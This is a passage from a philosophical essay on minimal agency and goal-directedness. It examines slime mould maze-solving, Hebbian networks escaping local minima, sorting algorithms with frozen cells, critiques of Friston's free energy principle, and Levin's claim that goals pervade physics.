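where μ sets how strongly the tube responds to flow.

Take two tubes that join the same two food sources, and let μ = 1. Substituting Q into the second equation gives L d(ln D)/dt = P − L for each tube. P is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(L_1\ln D_1-L_2\ln D_2\right)=L_2-L_1$$

If tube 1 is shorter, the quantity in brackets grows at a constant rate forever. But the sum of the two conductivities tends to 1, so D₁ can't grow without limit, and D₂ must shrink to zero. The short tube therefore ends up carrying all the flow, however thin it was at the start. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 2 and the conductivities start at 0.1 and 0.9. The short tube carries a flow of 0.18, which is more than it needs to maintain its conductivity of 0.1, so it grows. The long one carries 0.82, which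 is less than 0.9, so it shrinks.

With μ = 2, the short tube wins only if the long one starts out less than four times as conductive. If the short tube starts at 0.1 and the long one at 0.9, the long one survives despite being the worse route. Tero and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated the maze. With μ = 1, the shortest path won from every start. With larger values, the network settled on a path faster, but which path depended on the start. With smaller values, the competing paths all survived. Tero and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental evidence for the link between flow and thickness is only qualitative. The model therefore shows that relaxation could solve the maze, but not that the organism works in exactly this way.

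*On Having No Head* describes the slime mould as a living medium that carries out a least-action or minimization principle. It suggests that the slime mould could be a starting point for understanding goal-directed activity in more complex cases. The comparison is fair when μ = 1, but it groups the slime mould in the maze with the marble in a bowl rather than with Romeo.

### Out of the trap

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave the same organism a problem that gradient following can't solve. The problem comes from robotics, where a robot that heads straight for its target can get stuck in a U-shaped obstacle.

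The plasmodium leaves a mat of translucent slime as it crawls. Reid and colleagues first offered plasmodia a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the ends. When slime covered one arm, 39 of 40 plasmodia took the clean one. When slime covered both, they showed no preference and still went to the food.

For the main experiment, Reid and colleagues laid a U-shaped sheet of acetate on agar jelly between the plasmodium and a well of glucose solution. Glucose diffused through the agar under the acetate, and its gradient drew the plasmodium into the U. The plasmodium couldn't cross the dry acetate, so it had to back out and go round to reach the glucose. Half of the 48 dishes had clean agar. In the others, another plasmodium had already covered the agar with slime, which hid the new plasmodium's own trail.

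On clean agar, 23 of 24 plasmodia reached the glucose within 120 hours, compared with 8 of 24 on slime-coated agar. The plasmodia on slime also spent longer in the trap and almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered, though their average speed was about the same. Without a trap, plasmodia on both surfaces did about equally well, so the slime coating hadn't stopped them from detecting glucose. This is good evidence that the trail helps them escape, although the 8 successes on slime suggest there are other ways out.

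The plasmodium reaches the glucose sooner by first moving away from it. But a simple rule could produce this behaviour: follow the glucose and prefer ground without slime. A marble would escape a hollow in a similar way if it left a deposit wherever it rolled, filling the hollow until it could roll over the edge. If the whole dish is already coated with slime, the plasmodium's own trail makes no difference, because there is no clean ground to prefer. Reid and colleagues call the mechanism simple and don't claim that the plasmodium foresees the way round.

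They call the trail an external memory, though like the oil droplet's trail, it isn't a memory in the sense used here. But the slime mould also seems to have an internal record. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that tubes near food thicken while more distant ones shrink, and suggests that this pattern can affect the cell's response when it later meets food in the same direction. Hallgren notes that cognitive scientists might deny that the slime mould is an agent partly because it has no memory. They would have to mean something more demanding by "memory" than a lasting internal trace that affects behaviour.

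### Parts in conflict

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, places the means of escaping a local minimum inside the system. He traces local minima to conflicts between parts, where a change that suits one part makes things worse for another. He compares the agency of a whole with that of its parts rather than trying to say which things are agents in absolute terms. In his account, a whole has more agency than its parts if its organisation lets them do better what they already tend to do.

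A network of six units, divided into two trios, shows how this could happen. Each unit is in one of two states, + or −. Every pair of units has a connection that pulls them towards the same state, with strength 1 inside a trio and 0.6 between trios. One unit at a time, chosen at random, takes whichever state its connections favour overall. The network's energy measures the conflict. It is the total strength of the connections between units that differ, minus that of the connections between units that match. Each time a unit switches state, this energy falls.

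When all six units match, the energy is −11.4. When the units match within each trio but the two trios differ, the energy is higher, at −0.6, but the network is stuck there because each unit's own trio pulls it toward its current state with a strength of 2, while the other trio pulls it toward the opposite state with a strength of only 1.8.

If the network starts from a random state, it reaches full agreement seven times out of eight. Agreement is more common because, when a trio is split two to one, each unit in the majority gets opposite pulls from its two trio partners. These cancel out, so the other trio determines which way that unit goes.

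Now let the connections learn. After the network settles, each connection gets stronger by 0.01 if its two units match and weaker by 0.01 if they differ. Then a shock scrambles the units' states, and the network settles again. This is Hebbian learning, which needs no teacher and no score for the whole network. If 90 of the first 100 settlings end in agreement, the connections inside the trios reach 2 and those between them reach 1.4. The other trio now pulls with 4.2 and a unit's own trio with only 4, so the two trios can no longer stay opposed. One trio switches, a unit at a time:

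| Units switched | Energy with the original connections | Energy with the learned connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −3.8 | −8.2 |
| 3 | −11.4 | −24.6 |

The network always follows a gradient downhill on the landscape set by its present connections, but its own history has reshaped that landscape. On the landscape set by its original connections, the same path goes uphill before it goes down, which is what Watson means by delayed gratification.

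Watson considers the objection that the learned network might just be a different system with a different energy, which would leave no reason to call its result better. He answers that we should judge the result by what the parts were doing before. In the example, full agreement satisfies all 15 of the original connections, whereas the stalemate satisfies only 6. This is a good answer when the original constraints still exist, as they would if they came from a food shortage affecting every cell in a colony. It is less convincing for the six-unit network by itself, because learning has overwritten the original connection strengths and nothing in the network depends on them any longer.

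The learning also has no measure of how good a result is. It favours the states the network reaches most often, which helps only if good states are easy to reach. Watson says that they generally are when the constraints involve pairs of parts, and that learning can even favour good states the system has never visited. But if the network rarely reached the best state, the same learning could make that state even rarer.

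Watson's scale starts very low, with a ball that has enough momentum to roll over a small bump into a deeper hollow. He says its momentum carries a little information about the slope it has come down, which helps if the slopes ahead are similar. He considers this very close to no agency, because momentum records only one direction and the ball loses that record when it turns. By this standard, a marble in a dry bowl might score slightly above zero, but the marble in syrup would not.

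### Climbing by accident

Noise can also carry a marble over a ridge. With a noise strength of 0.2, climbing out of the shallow valley has a weight of e^-5, or about 0.7%, while climbing back out of the deep valley has a weight of e^-15, or about 3 in 10 million. So the noisy marble eventually reaches the deep valley and hardly ever returns, although nothing in the marble encodes where that valley is. Someone who saw only the successful crossing might think the marble had made a sacrifice to reach the deep valley.

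Watson doesn't count this as goal-directed, because he requires the uphill moves to depend on the particular features of the landscape. The marble's moves don't, since it climbs the outer wall of the shallow valley as readily as it climbs the ridge to the same height, even though only the ridge leads to a deeper valley. The learned network doesn't need to make such failed attempts.

Another test is to move the deep valley to the other side of the shallow one, with a ridge of the same height between them. The noisy marble would find it about as quickly as before. A system that had learned the old way out would go the wrong way at first, and that mistake would be evidence that it had learned something about the old landscape.

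### Sorting numbers around a broken cell

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for delayed gratification in programs that put lists of numbers in order. They chose sorting as a model of how a body arranges its organs. For example, if experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, they move to roughly the right places as the tadpole becomes a frog. A sorting program is a useful comparison because it is short and contains no undiscovered mechanism.

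Zhang and colleagues changed three standard sorting algorithms in two ways. Normally, one controller has access to the whole list and moves the numbers. In their version, each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule, and all the cells run in parallel. In bubble sort, for instance, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. Insertion sort also swaps neighbours, but a cell moves left only once the cells to its left are in order. In selection sort, a cell can swap with a distant one. The second change was to "freeze" some cells, so that they didn't make the moves their rule required. Other cells could still move some of the frozen cells, but the rest were immovable.

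The new versions left fewer cells out of order than the traditional ones when some cells were frozen. Which rule left the fewest errors depended on whether other cells could move the frozen ones. With three movable frozen cells, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 errors and selection sort 13.24. With three immovable cells, bubble sort left 5.37 and selection sort 2.91.

To measure delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues used "sortedness", the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell on their left (the first cell always counts). When sortedness fell and then recovered, they subtracted the fall from the rise that followed and divided the result by the fall. They averaged the score over 100 runs for each condition:

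| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues point out that a random walker wouldn't move backwards more often when there were more obstacles, so they conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to their circumstances. They find this remarkable because the rules are deterministic and include no step for detecting a frozen cell or checking whether a move has worked.

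However, the scores in the first row come from lists with no frozen cells, so there was nothing to go round. A list of four numbers shows what is happening:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, which gives a delayed gratification score of 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order falls at every step. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers this number, because it corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. So bubble and insertion sort, the two rules that showed the trend, never move away from the sorted list by this measure, with or without frozen cells. The detour appears only when one measures progress by sortedness.

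Sortedness is also a reasonable measure, and the trend with frozen cells still needs explaining. But frozen cells prevent some swaps and change the order of others, which could alter the size of the dips and recoveries without any cell responding to the damage. The trend could therefore be a side effect of a fixed rule, even if a random walk is ruled out.

Zhang and colleagues found another such side effect when they mixed cells that followed different rules. Halfway through sorting, cells with the same rule tended to be next to each other, although no cell could detect another's rule. In the mixture of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours from the same group peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 when both groups followed the same rule. The researchers write that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for each other. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that cells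 with the faster rule reach their places first and so end up together for a while.

### Would it still make the sacrifice?

A system that accepts a loss for the sake of a later gain should stop doing so once it can tell that the gain is impossible. This test adapts one in *Discovering Agents* that cuts an action off from its effects. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, suppose the 2 and the 3 are frozen and immovable. The 4 and the 1 still swap, and sortedness drops to 50% and stays there because no further swap is possible. The cells make this swap whether or not a gain can follow, because their rule compares only two numbers.

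The slime mould might well fail too. If Reid and colleagues had closed the open end of the U, the plasmodium would presumably still have left its slime-covered corner for any clean ground it could find. But James's frog would also keep exploring under a sealed jar, and its escape from an open one is still not an accident. When an animal can't tell whether there is a way out, it is sensible to try somewhere new.

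Unlike the sorting cells, the frog and the slime mould respond to something that usually goes with being stuck. The frog changes direction after it hits the glass, and the plasmodium turns away from places where it has already been. Reid and colleagues showed that hiding this signal from the plasmodium makes it much worse at escaping. A sorting cell has no such signal, because a failed swap changes nothing in its rule. Responding to being stuck doesn't require foresight, though. A system with foresight would have to distinguish a sealed trap from an open one before trying to get out.

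## A particle that infers its own actions: uncertainty and planning

A system can tell a sealed trap from an open one in advance only if something inside it depends on what would happen if it moved. The free energy principle describes physical things as if they carried models of their surroundings, and it describes some of them as if those models included their own actions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators first presented it as a theory of the brain, but they now apply it to almost anything that lasts, including stones. It covers both the marble and a person planning a journey, and some of its users think it also gives a threshold for agency.

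### Inside, outside and the blanket

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) divide the world into four sets of states. For a room whose thermostat responds to accumulated error, these could be:

- External states (η): the temperature of the air and the weather outdoors.
- Sensory states (s): the bend of the metal strip, which the air affects.
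- Internal states (μ): the accumulated error, z.
- Active states (a): the opening of the heater's valve, which affects the air.

The inside and the outside never influence each other directly:

$$\begin{aligned}\dot\eta&=f_\eta(\eta,s,a)+\text{noise}, &\dot s&=f_s(\eta,s,a)+\text{noise}\\ \dot a&=f_a(s,a,\mu)+\text{noise}, &\dot\mu&=f_\mu(s,a,\mu)+\text{noise}\end{aligned}$$

No equation contains both η and μ. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket, a statistical term for a set of variables that, once known, makes everything outside it uninformative about what is inside. The blanket and the internal states make up a "particle", whatever its size.

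Each history of the blanket has a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories. Pairing the two means the internal states can be treated as representing a probability distribution over external states. In the heated room, for example, z settles at 2.2 when it is 0 °C outdoors and at 3.3 when it is −10 °C, so a higher z represents colder weather.

Friston's group calls such a distribution a belief. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses the word to mean only a probability distribution, not a thought that could be true or false. "Inference" likewise means only that the internal states change so that the distribution they stand for keeps up with the evidence.

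### Surprise and free energy

A generative model gives the joint probability p(η, s) of hidden causes η and the sensations s they produce. The surprise of a sensation is −ln p(s), which measures how improbable the sensation is and doesn't imply a feeling of surprise. A sensation with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

For the noisy marble in syrup, the long-run probability of each position is proportional to e^(−U/D), so the surprise of a position is U/D plus a constant. Rolling downhill is therefore the same as reducing surprise. This description is correct, but it adds nothing to what we already knew about marbles.

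When causes are hidden, calculating surprise exactly means adding up the contributions of every possible cause, which is often impractical. Variational free energy, F, is a substitute that is easier to calculate. If q(η) is the distribution the internal states stand for, then

$$F=\sum_\eta q(\eta)\ln\frac{q(\eta)}{p(\eta,s)}=-\ln p(s)+\sum_\eta q(\eta)\ln\frac{q(\eta)}{p(\eta\mid s)}$$

The first form uses only q and the model. In the second, the last term measures how far q is from the correct distribution given the sensation. It is zero if q is correct and positive otherwise, so F can't be lower than the surprise.

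Suppose a lizard can feel whether its skin is warm but can't see whether it is in the sun. Its model gives the sun a probability of 90%, and says that its skin will be warm 80% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade. The lizard feels cold:

| Situation | Surprise | Error in q | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feels cold, still 90% sure of sun | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| Feels cold, now 69% sure of sun | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
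| Moves and feels warm, now 97% sure of sun | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The lizard can remove the error in q by revising its belief, but it can reduce the surprise itself only by changing what it feels. Active inference means lowering F in both ways.

The model's 90% works as both a forecast and a preference, since a lizard whose model gave the shade a probability of 90% would move the other way. This is mathematically convenient but an odd way to describe people. A prisoner can be almost certain that he will wake up in his cell tomorrow and still want to be elsewhere. Describing him in these terms requires separate probabilities for what he wants and what he expects.

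### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues classify particles by which states they have, how much those states fluctuate, and which states affect which others. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inert | Has no active states | A thermometer in the sea, if its effect on the water is negligible |
| Active | Has active states, which depend on its internal states | A bead or a marble that pushes on the liquid around it |
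| Dissipative | Active, with random fluctuations in its own states | A microscopic bead |
| Conservative | Active, with negligible fluctuations in its own states | A 5-gram marble |
| Ordinary | Its active states directly influence its internal states | A marble, whose surface pushes back on its core |
| Strange | Conservative, and its active states don't directly influence its internal states | A helmsman who learns the rudder's angle only from how the boat turns |

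Conservative particles follow paths of least action because almost no noise disturbs them. This action is different from the S of a thrown ball. Like the marble's J, it measures departures from the particle's own rule of motion. Weaker noise makes any departure less likely, as it does for the marble, and in the limit of no noise the particle follows its rule exactly. A dissipative particle's actual paths scatter around its most likely one. Following a least-action path is not evidence of a goal in either the particle or the marble.

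Even a conservative particle can be uncertain, because the noise outside it need not be negligible, just as wind can push a boat off course however steady the helmsman's hands are.

In an ordinary particle, active states directly influence internal states. They are part of the data from which the internal states can infer external ones, so the particle has no need to infer its own actions. In a strange particle, only sensory states directly influence internal states. Its actions, like external states, are therefore hidden causes of what it senses, and the distribution its internal states represent must cover both. Similarly, when the boat swings to the left, the helmsman can infer something about both the wind and the rudder. In this sense, only strange particles infer their own actions.

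This ability is weaker than it sounds. The thermostat's accumulated error, z, depends only on the sensor and has no direct link from the valve, so if the noise is negligible, the thermostat seems to meet the definition of a strange particle. The value of z also indicates how far the valve is open, because the heater supplies 9z at 20 °C. But few people would say the thermostat works out what it is doing.

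A strange particle also can't infer that it is the one acting. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) proposes that this inference requires beliefs about beliefs. In a metacognitive particle, higher-level internal states represent a distribution over lower-level ones, so they can also represent the link between those lower-level states and the particle's actions. The strength of the particle's sense of agency is then the mutual information between the lower-level states and the actions, which is how much knowing one would reveal about the other, according to the particle's own beliefs.

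For two equally likely acts, this is 0.69 nats if, under the higher level's model, the lower level always determines the act, 0.19 if they match 80% of the time, and 0 if they are unrelated. The measure is subjective and can be wrong. Someone who presses a disconnected button, believing that it closes a lift's doors, would score highly without having any effect on the doors.

### Choosing between two doors

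The lizard's F depends on what it feels now. To compare acts it hasn't yet performed, it needs a quantity that depends on what each of them would lead to. Friston and colleagues use expected free energy, which they derive as the action for the paths of a strange particle's internal and active states. For a possible course of action a,

$$G(a)=\mathbb E\left[-\ln p(s)\right]-\mathbb E\left[\sum_\eta p(\eta\mid s,a)\ln\frac{p(\eta\mid s,a)}{p(\eta\mid a)}\right]$$

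where the averages are over the sensations that a would probably produce. The first term is the expected cost, which is high when the act would lead to sensations that the model treats as untypical of the particle. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the sensations would change the particle's beliefs about the outside.

The name is slightly misleading. If q is always correct, F equals the surprise, so averaging F over future sensations would give only the first term.

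Suppose cheese is behind either the left or the right door, with equal odds, and a lamp round the corner shows which. A mouse has time for two moves, and each door locks behind it. The mouse's model assigns a probability of 90% to finding cheese, so finding it has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and missing it has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. For simplicity, seeing the lamp has a surprisal of zero.

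| Plan | Expected cost | Expected information gain | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a door | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Look at the lamp, then choose | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.59 |

Looking at the lamp removes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. Guessing removes just as much, because the mouse finds out where the cheese was once it is behind the door. The plans differ only in expected cost, which is lower for looking first because the mouse gets the information while it can still use it. A mouse that cared only about cheese and planned two moves ahead would therefore look at the lamp too.

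The information term matters more when planning is short-sighted. If the mouse evaluated only its next move, looking at the lamp and standing still would score the same without this term, so the 0.69 nats would favour looking. But G counts useless information equally. A lamp showing how a coin had landed in the next room would also be worth 0.69 nats if the mouse's model included the coin.

### Does an agent have to be uncertain?

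If the mouse already knew that the cheese was on the left, it would learn nothing from the lamp. If it were 90% sure, the lamp would remove 0.33 nats of uncertainty. A system that stored only its best guess would store "left" in both cases, and also when left was only slightly more likely than right, so it would have no basis for looking in one case and not in another.

This suggests a stricter version of the uncertainty requirement, in which the degree of uncertainty has to affect behaviour. Two mice with the same best guess but different confidence should behave differently when looking takes effort. Without this condition, an observer could read a spread of possibilities into almost any internal state. For example, the bend of a thermostat's metal strip could be said to stand for a bell curve centred on 19 °C, but the observer adds the curve's width, which has no effect on the heater.

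Requiring uncertainty for every act would be too strict, though. Someone who switches on a familiar light may have no doubt about what will happen, but she still does it on purpose. At most, an agent may need to be able to respond to uncertainty when it arises.

### Temporal depth as a threshold

At the start of the mouse's task, F is the same for both plans because the mouse hasn't yet sensed anything that distinguishes them. Only a model that predicts future events can tell them apart. Some users of the free energy principle therefore place the threshold for full agency at temporal depth, meaning the system has a model of what would follow from actions it has not yet taken.

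On this view, a cooling cup of tea is goal-directed in a modest sense, because it reliably approaches room temperature. But its rate of cooling depends only on the current temperature difference, and it has no model of what it might do about that difference. Someone who thinks the tea may be too hot can consider adding cold milk, or take a careful sip first to find out. Like the mouse's plans, the sip has an expected cost and an expected information gain.

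A goal in this sense is an intended future state, which may or may not come about. People have such goals, but the weather doesn't. Neither does natural selection, because it works on organisms that actually exist and doesn't compare those that other mutations would have produced. A single cell also falls below the threshold for the more advanced kind of agency, so the swimming bacterium would not qualify.

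This is similar to Davoody Beni's definition of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models. It explains why it is natural to say that a person failed to reach her goal but not that a storm did.

Temporal depth is less convincing when it is explained by calling planners "non-Markovian". A process is Markovian if its present state is all one needs to predict what it will do next, apart from noise. The cooling tea is Markovian, and so is a person if her present state includes her brain. If we leave out her brain, she looks non-Markovian. But a thermostat with accumulated error also looks non-Markovian if we leave out z, and it has memory without any model of acts it might perform. The test should be whether some present state depends on the consequences of acts not yet taken.

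Above the threshold, temporal depth comes in degrees, since one system might consider a single move and another a whole journey. It seems to be zero in systems that represent no consequences, but it is less clear that there is a sharp line just above zero. For example, *E. coli*'s longer uphill runs could be called either a very shallow prediction or a simple response to the past.

### Objections to the mathematics

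In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle on the simplest systems that can both sense and act, which have linear equations, weak connections and random noise. They found that two of its requirements hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. The first is that the inside and outside of the system are statistically independent given the blanket between them. The second is that the circulating flows that keep the system away from equilibrium do not couple the inside to the outside. To meet both, a system needs a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in living things.

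The inside and the outside can remain correlated even without a direct connection, because a blanket's present state need not preserve everything that has passed through it. Similarly, two neighbours who talked through a wall yesterday still share the news today, even if no sound is passing through the wall now.

Aguilera and colleagues also object to the principle's use of the average motion of all systems whose blankets are in the same state as a guide to how a system's average state changes. They argue that this ignores each system's history. If half the people at a crossroads are walking north and the other half south, their average velocity is zero even though all of them are moving.

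Newer versions of the principle are limited to the claim that systems perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this is like saying a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, from which we can infer little about what any one organism will do.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts most of these derivations but doesn't think they are fatal to the principle. He agrees that the version based on momentary states is unsuitable for some simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* takes this approach.

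Fixing the blanket's whole history makes the outside and the inside independent, provided that they started out independent and have unrelated noise. The probability of a complete history is a product of factors, one for each small change in each state. Since no equation contains both η and μ, no factor does either. Once the blanket's history is fixed, the product therefore splits into a part about the outside and a part about the inside.

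However, a physical thing can use only its present internal state, and the path version doesn't guarantee that this state retains enough of the past to track the outside well.

### Whose model is it?

Other critics argue that Markov blankets belong to scientists' models and not to the things being modelled. A statistician chooses some variables and then finds the blanket around one of them, so different variables would give a different blanket. It is easy to mistake this boundary in the model for a boundary in the world. The membrane is a natural choice for a bacterium, but an animal has a blanket around each cell, each organ and its whole body, so finding a blanket doesn't tell us which of these is the agent.

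Ramstead and colleagues answer that there are two levels of modelling. The scientist's model is a map, and the part of the world it represents also behaves "as if it were a map". This shows that one can use the principle without confusing a model with its subject. But it doesn't answer the objection about choice, because whether something behaves like a map depends on which of its states one chooses to match with which features of its surroundings.

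The Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine, is a concrete example of the problem. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) describes the governor as performing active inference.

A simplified version shows how little this takes. Suppose that the governor's "model" is a bell curve for the engine's speed v, centred on the set point v₀ with variance σ². The surprise of a given speed is then

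$$\frac{(v-v_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

and its slope is (v − v₀)/σ². Correcting the speed in proportion to the error is the same as moving down this slope. The centre of the bell curve restates the set point, and σ² restates how strongly the governor responds. So any proportional controller can be described as reducing surprise, and the description adds nothing that an engineer couldn't already read off the machine.

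A defender can fairly say that this isn't a problem, because the governor does regulate the engine and the mathematics correctly identifies what the governor has in common with a lizard. But then minimising free energy can't be what makes the lizard an agent unless the governor is an agent too.

Another objection is that the principle leaves out self-maintenance. Ramstead and colleagues say that it starts from a stipulated definition of a thing, which already divides it into inside, outside and blanket. A bacterium has to keep making the membrane that separates its inside from its outside, but the four equations assume this separation. They can describe how a cell behaves while it lasts, but not how it keeps itself in existence. Anyone who thinks agency consists in that work will therefore find the account incomplete.

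### Looking as if it plans

Ramstead and colleagues compare the principle to that of stationary action, a piece of mathematics that scientists use to derive testable models but that experiments don't test directly. They grant that the principle they discuss is "vacuously true for all sorts of particles", and regard this as an advantage. In their view, cognition is a more complicated version of what simpler systems do, and anyone who insists on a difference in principle between cognitive and non-cognitive systems is assuming something like a life force.

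That last step isn't justified. A refrigerator pumps heat and a stone doesn't, though both obey the same laws. The arrangement of their parts explains the difference, without any special cooling force. Arrangement could also explain why some systems plan and others don't.

If Ramstead and colleagues are right that their framework can't distinguish real cognition from the appearance of it, then setting a threshold at temporal depth requires a claim beyond the framework about what happens inside particular systems.

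In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, Bruineberg distinguishes a Helmholtzian reading of the framework, which treats the mind as an inference machine, from a cybernetic reading and an enactive reading based on affordances. He argues that these readings lead to different accounts of agency, and that a purely Helmholtzian account is too limited. The readings share much the same mathematics, which is another reason to doubt that the mathematics alone determines what an agent is.

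The two-door example shows that something can fit the description of a planner without planning. One mouse works out the outcome of each course of action and chooses the one with the lowest G. Another has been rewarded so often for looking at the lamp and going to the lit side that it now does so out of habit. They make the same moves, and "minimises expected free energy" describes both. The steered walkers and the lucky survivors raised the same difficulty, except that here both mice are steering.

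An experimenter could tell the mice apart by letting each one learn that the lamp now lights up at random. She would do this with no doors or cheese nearby, so that neither mouse has a chance to fail first. Back at the start, a mouse that plans should stop checking the lamp, as long as looking takes some effort. A mouse that relies on habit should keep looking until enough failures have weakened the habit. If both stopped immediately, she would have to check that they hadn't just come to dislike the lamp, for instance by making it useful for finding something else.

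A thermostat can't pass a test like this, even if it is a strange particle, because it can respond to a change in the heater only after the change has affected the room.

Someone could build a mouse that passes the experimenter's tests without comparing any plans, by giving it a separate rule for every change the experimenter might make, including one for lamps that light up at random. But it would need more rules for every new combination of lamps, doors and rewards, whereas a planning mouse could reuse what it knows about what each does. Each new combination the mouse handles would therefore strengthen the evidence for planning, though a mouse with a long enough list of rules could pass any finite number of tests.

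## An electron: does agency have a zero?

An electron has no known parts and no stored set point, and nothing in it could compare one plan with another. If even an electron has a little agency, then presumably everything made of matter does, and the scale from marbles to people has no zero. Levin comes close to this view in the paper where he looks for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, writing that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics".

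### Levin's case

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution leaves no sharp line. An unbroken series of ancestors connects every animal with a mind to much humbler creatures, and it is implausible that parents without "true cognition" ever had offspring with it.
2. Engineering leaves no sharp line either. People can build robots with any proportion of living cells, and no percentage looks like the point at which preferences become real.
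3. Complex goals must have had simpler precursors.
4. So goal-directedness never begins from nothing, and physics already contains a minimal form of it.

Levin doesn't present the last step as a strict deduction, and he cites several other works to support it. But an electron has a goal only if the last step is true.

He arranges systems on an "axis of persuadability" by the most efficient way to change what they do. A mechanical clock is at the far left, because one has to alter its parts. Next come simple control loops, whose set points one can rewrite. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and people, at the far right, respond to reasons. For example, someone who wants a pigeon to distinguish films of dancing from films of martial arts could in principle control its neurons one by one, but a trainer gets the same result with rewards, knowing nothing about its brain.

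A system's place on the axis depends on how much prediction and control an approach gives for the knowledge and effort it takes. Levin insists that experiments, not definitions, must settle where a system belongs. *Against Mind-blindness* (Levin, 2025) describes claims about agency as "interaction protocol claims", which state what tools will work on a system.

### The smallest possible goal

Levin describes the bottom of the scale most directly in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. He writes that even bowling balls have "nano-goals because they follow least-action laws". His example is a roller coaster, where the engineer has to get the car up the hill but can trust it to come down by itself. Levin calls following an energy gradient the most basic goal, and says it is "not 0".

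He apparently also included indeterminacy in the minimum during an interview, which is summarised in a chapter list on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Agency, Attractors, & Observer-Dependent Computation in Biology & Beyond*. His written answer leaves indeterminacy out, and mentions quantum randomness only to say that nobody should look for free will in molecular events. Least action and indeterminacy are better treated as separate arguments, since a system could have either without the other.

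The written answer also combines being able to leave a job to a system with the system having a goal, but the first isn't enough to show the second. A space probe coasting with its engines off obeys the least-action principle, and its engineers can trust it to keep going without their help. But like Flint's satellite, it never returns to its course after a nudge, so it lacks the plasticity and persistence by which Levin himself, like Nagel, defines goal-directed systems.

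Having a nano-goal wouldn't make something an agent by Levin's own definition. The Levin Lab page defines an agent as a system that corrects errors against a set point, as a thermostat does. A bowling ball has no set point. He therefore seems to think that goals are everywhere, but that only systems with control loops are agents in the strict sense.

### Vague lines and real zeros

The first two premises support the claim that there is no sharp line, but a scale without a sharp line can still have a zero. For example, no single lost hair makes a man bald, but a man with no hair at all isn't even slightly hairy.

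Error correction behaves the same way. If the heater in the room with the proportional thermostat puts out k times the error instead of 9 times, and the set point stays at 20 °C, the room settles at (T₀ + 20k)/(1 + k), where T₀ is the outdoor temperature. The table shows what happens as the gain k decreases.

| Gain k | Room when it is 0 °C outdoors | Room when it is −10 °C outdoors | Share of the change cancelled |
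| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 18 °C | 17 °C | 90% |
| 1 | 10 °C | 5 °C | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 °C | −7.3 °C | 9% |
| 0 | 0 °C | −10 °C | 0% |

The gain can pass through every value on the way down without a jump, and the last row is still exactly zero. (The room goes on settling at the outdoor temperature, as a marble settles in a bowl, but the heater contributes nothing.)

This does involve a sharp line between a gain of zero and any gain above it, as Levin could object, but he hasn't shown that this kind of line is implausible. A controller with a gain of one in a million cancels about a millionth of a change in the weather, so almost nothing happens when a system crosses the line. His evolutionary argument rules out the sudden arrival of a great deal of cognition, but a very small amount could still arise where there was none.

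He also poses a dilemma about single cells. Either these little bags of chemicals have goals, or one must say when goals appear as a fertilised egg develops into a person. But an adult may speak French even if nobody can say when she started, and that doesn't mean the egg she came from spoke a little French. The egg had only the capacity to develop into someone who could learn it.

The hybrids between human and robot also do little to settle whether an electron has agency. A robot without living cells may still contain dozens of control loops, so both ends of the series correct errors. The series shows that the material matters less to agency than people thought. To reach an electron, one would have to take the robot apart, and its control loops would stop working long before then.

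In *Against Mind-blindness*, Levin compares his framework with the theory of electromagnetism, which showed that lightning, magnets and light are aspects of one thing. This is a good argument for putting very different systems on one scale, but some systems may still score zero on it, just as a neutrino has no electric charge. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines biological intelligence as efficiency in searching a space of possible solutions. If one measures efficiency against blind search, a system that does no better scores zero.

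### The thermos

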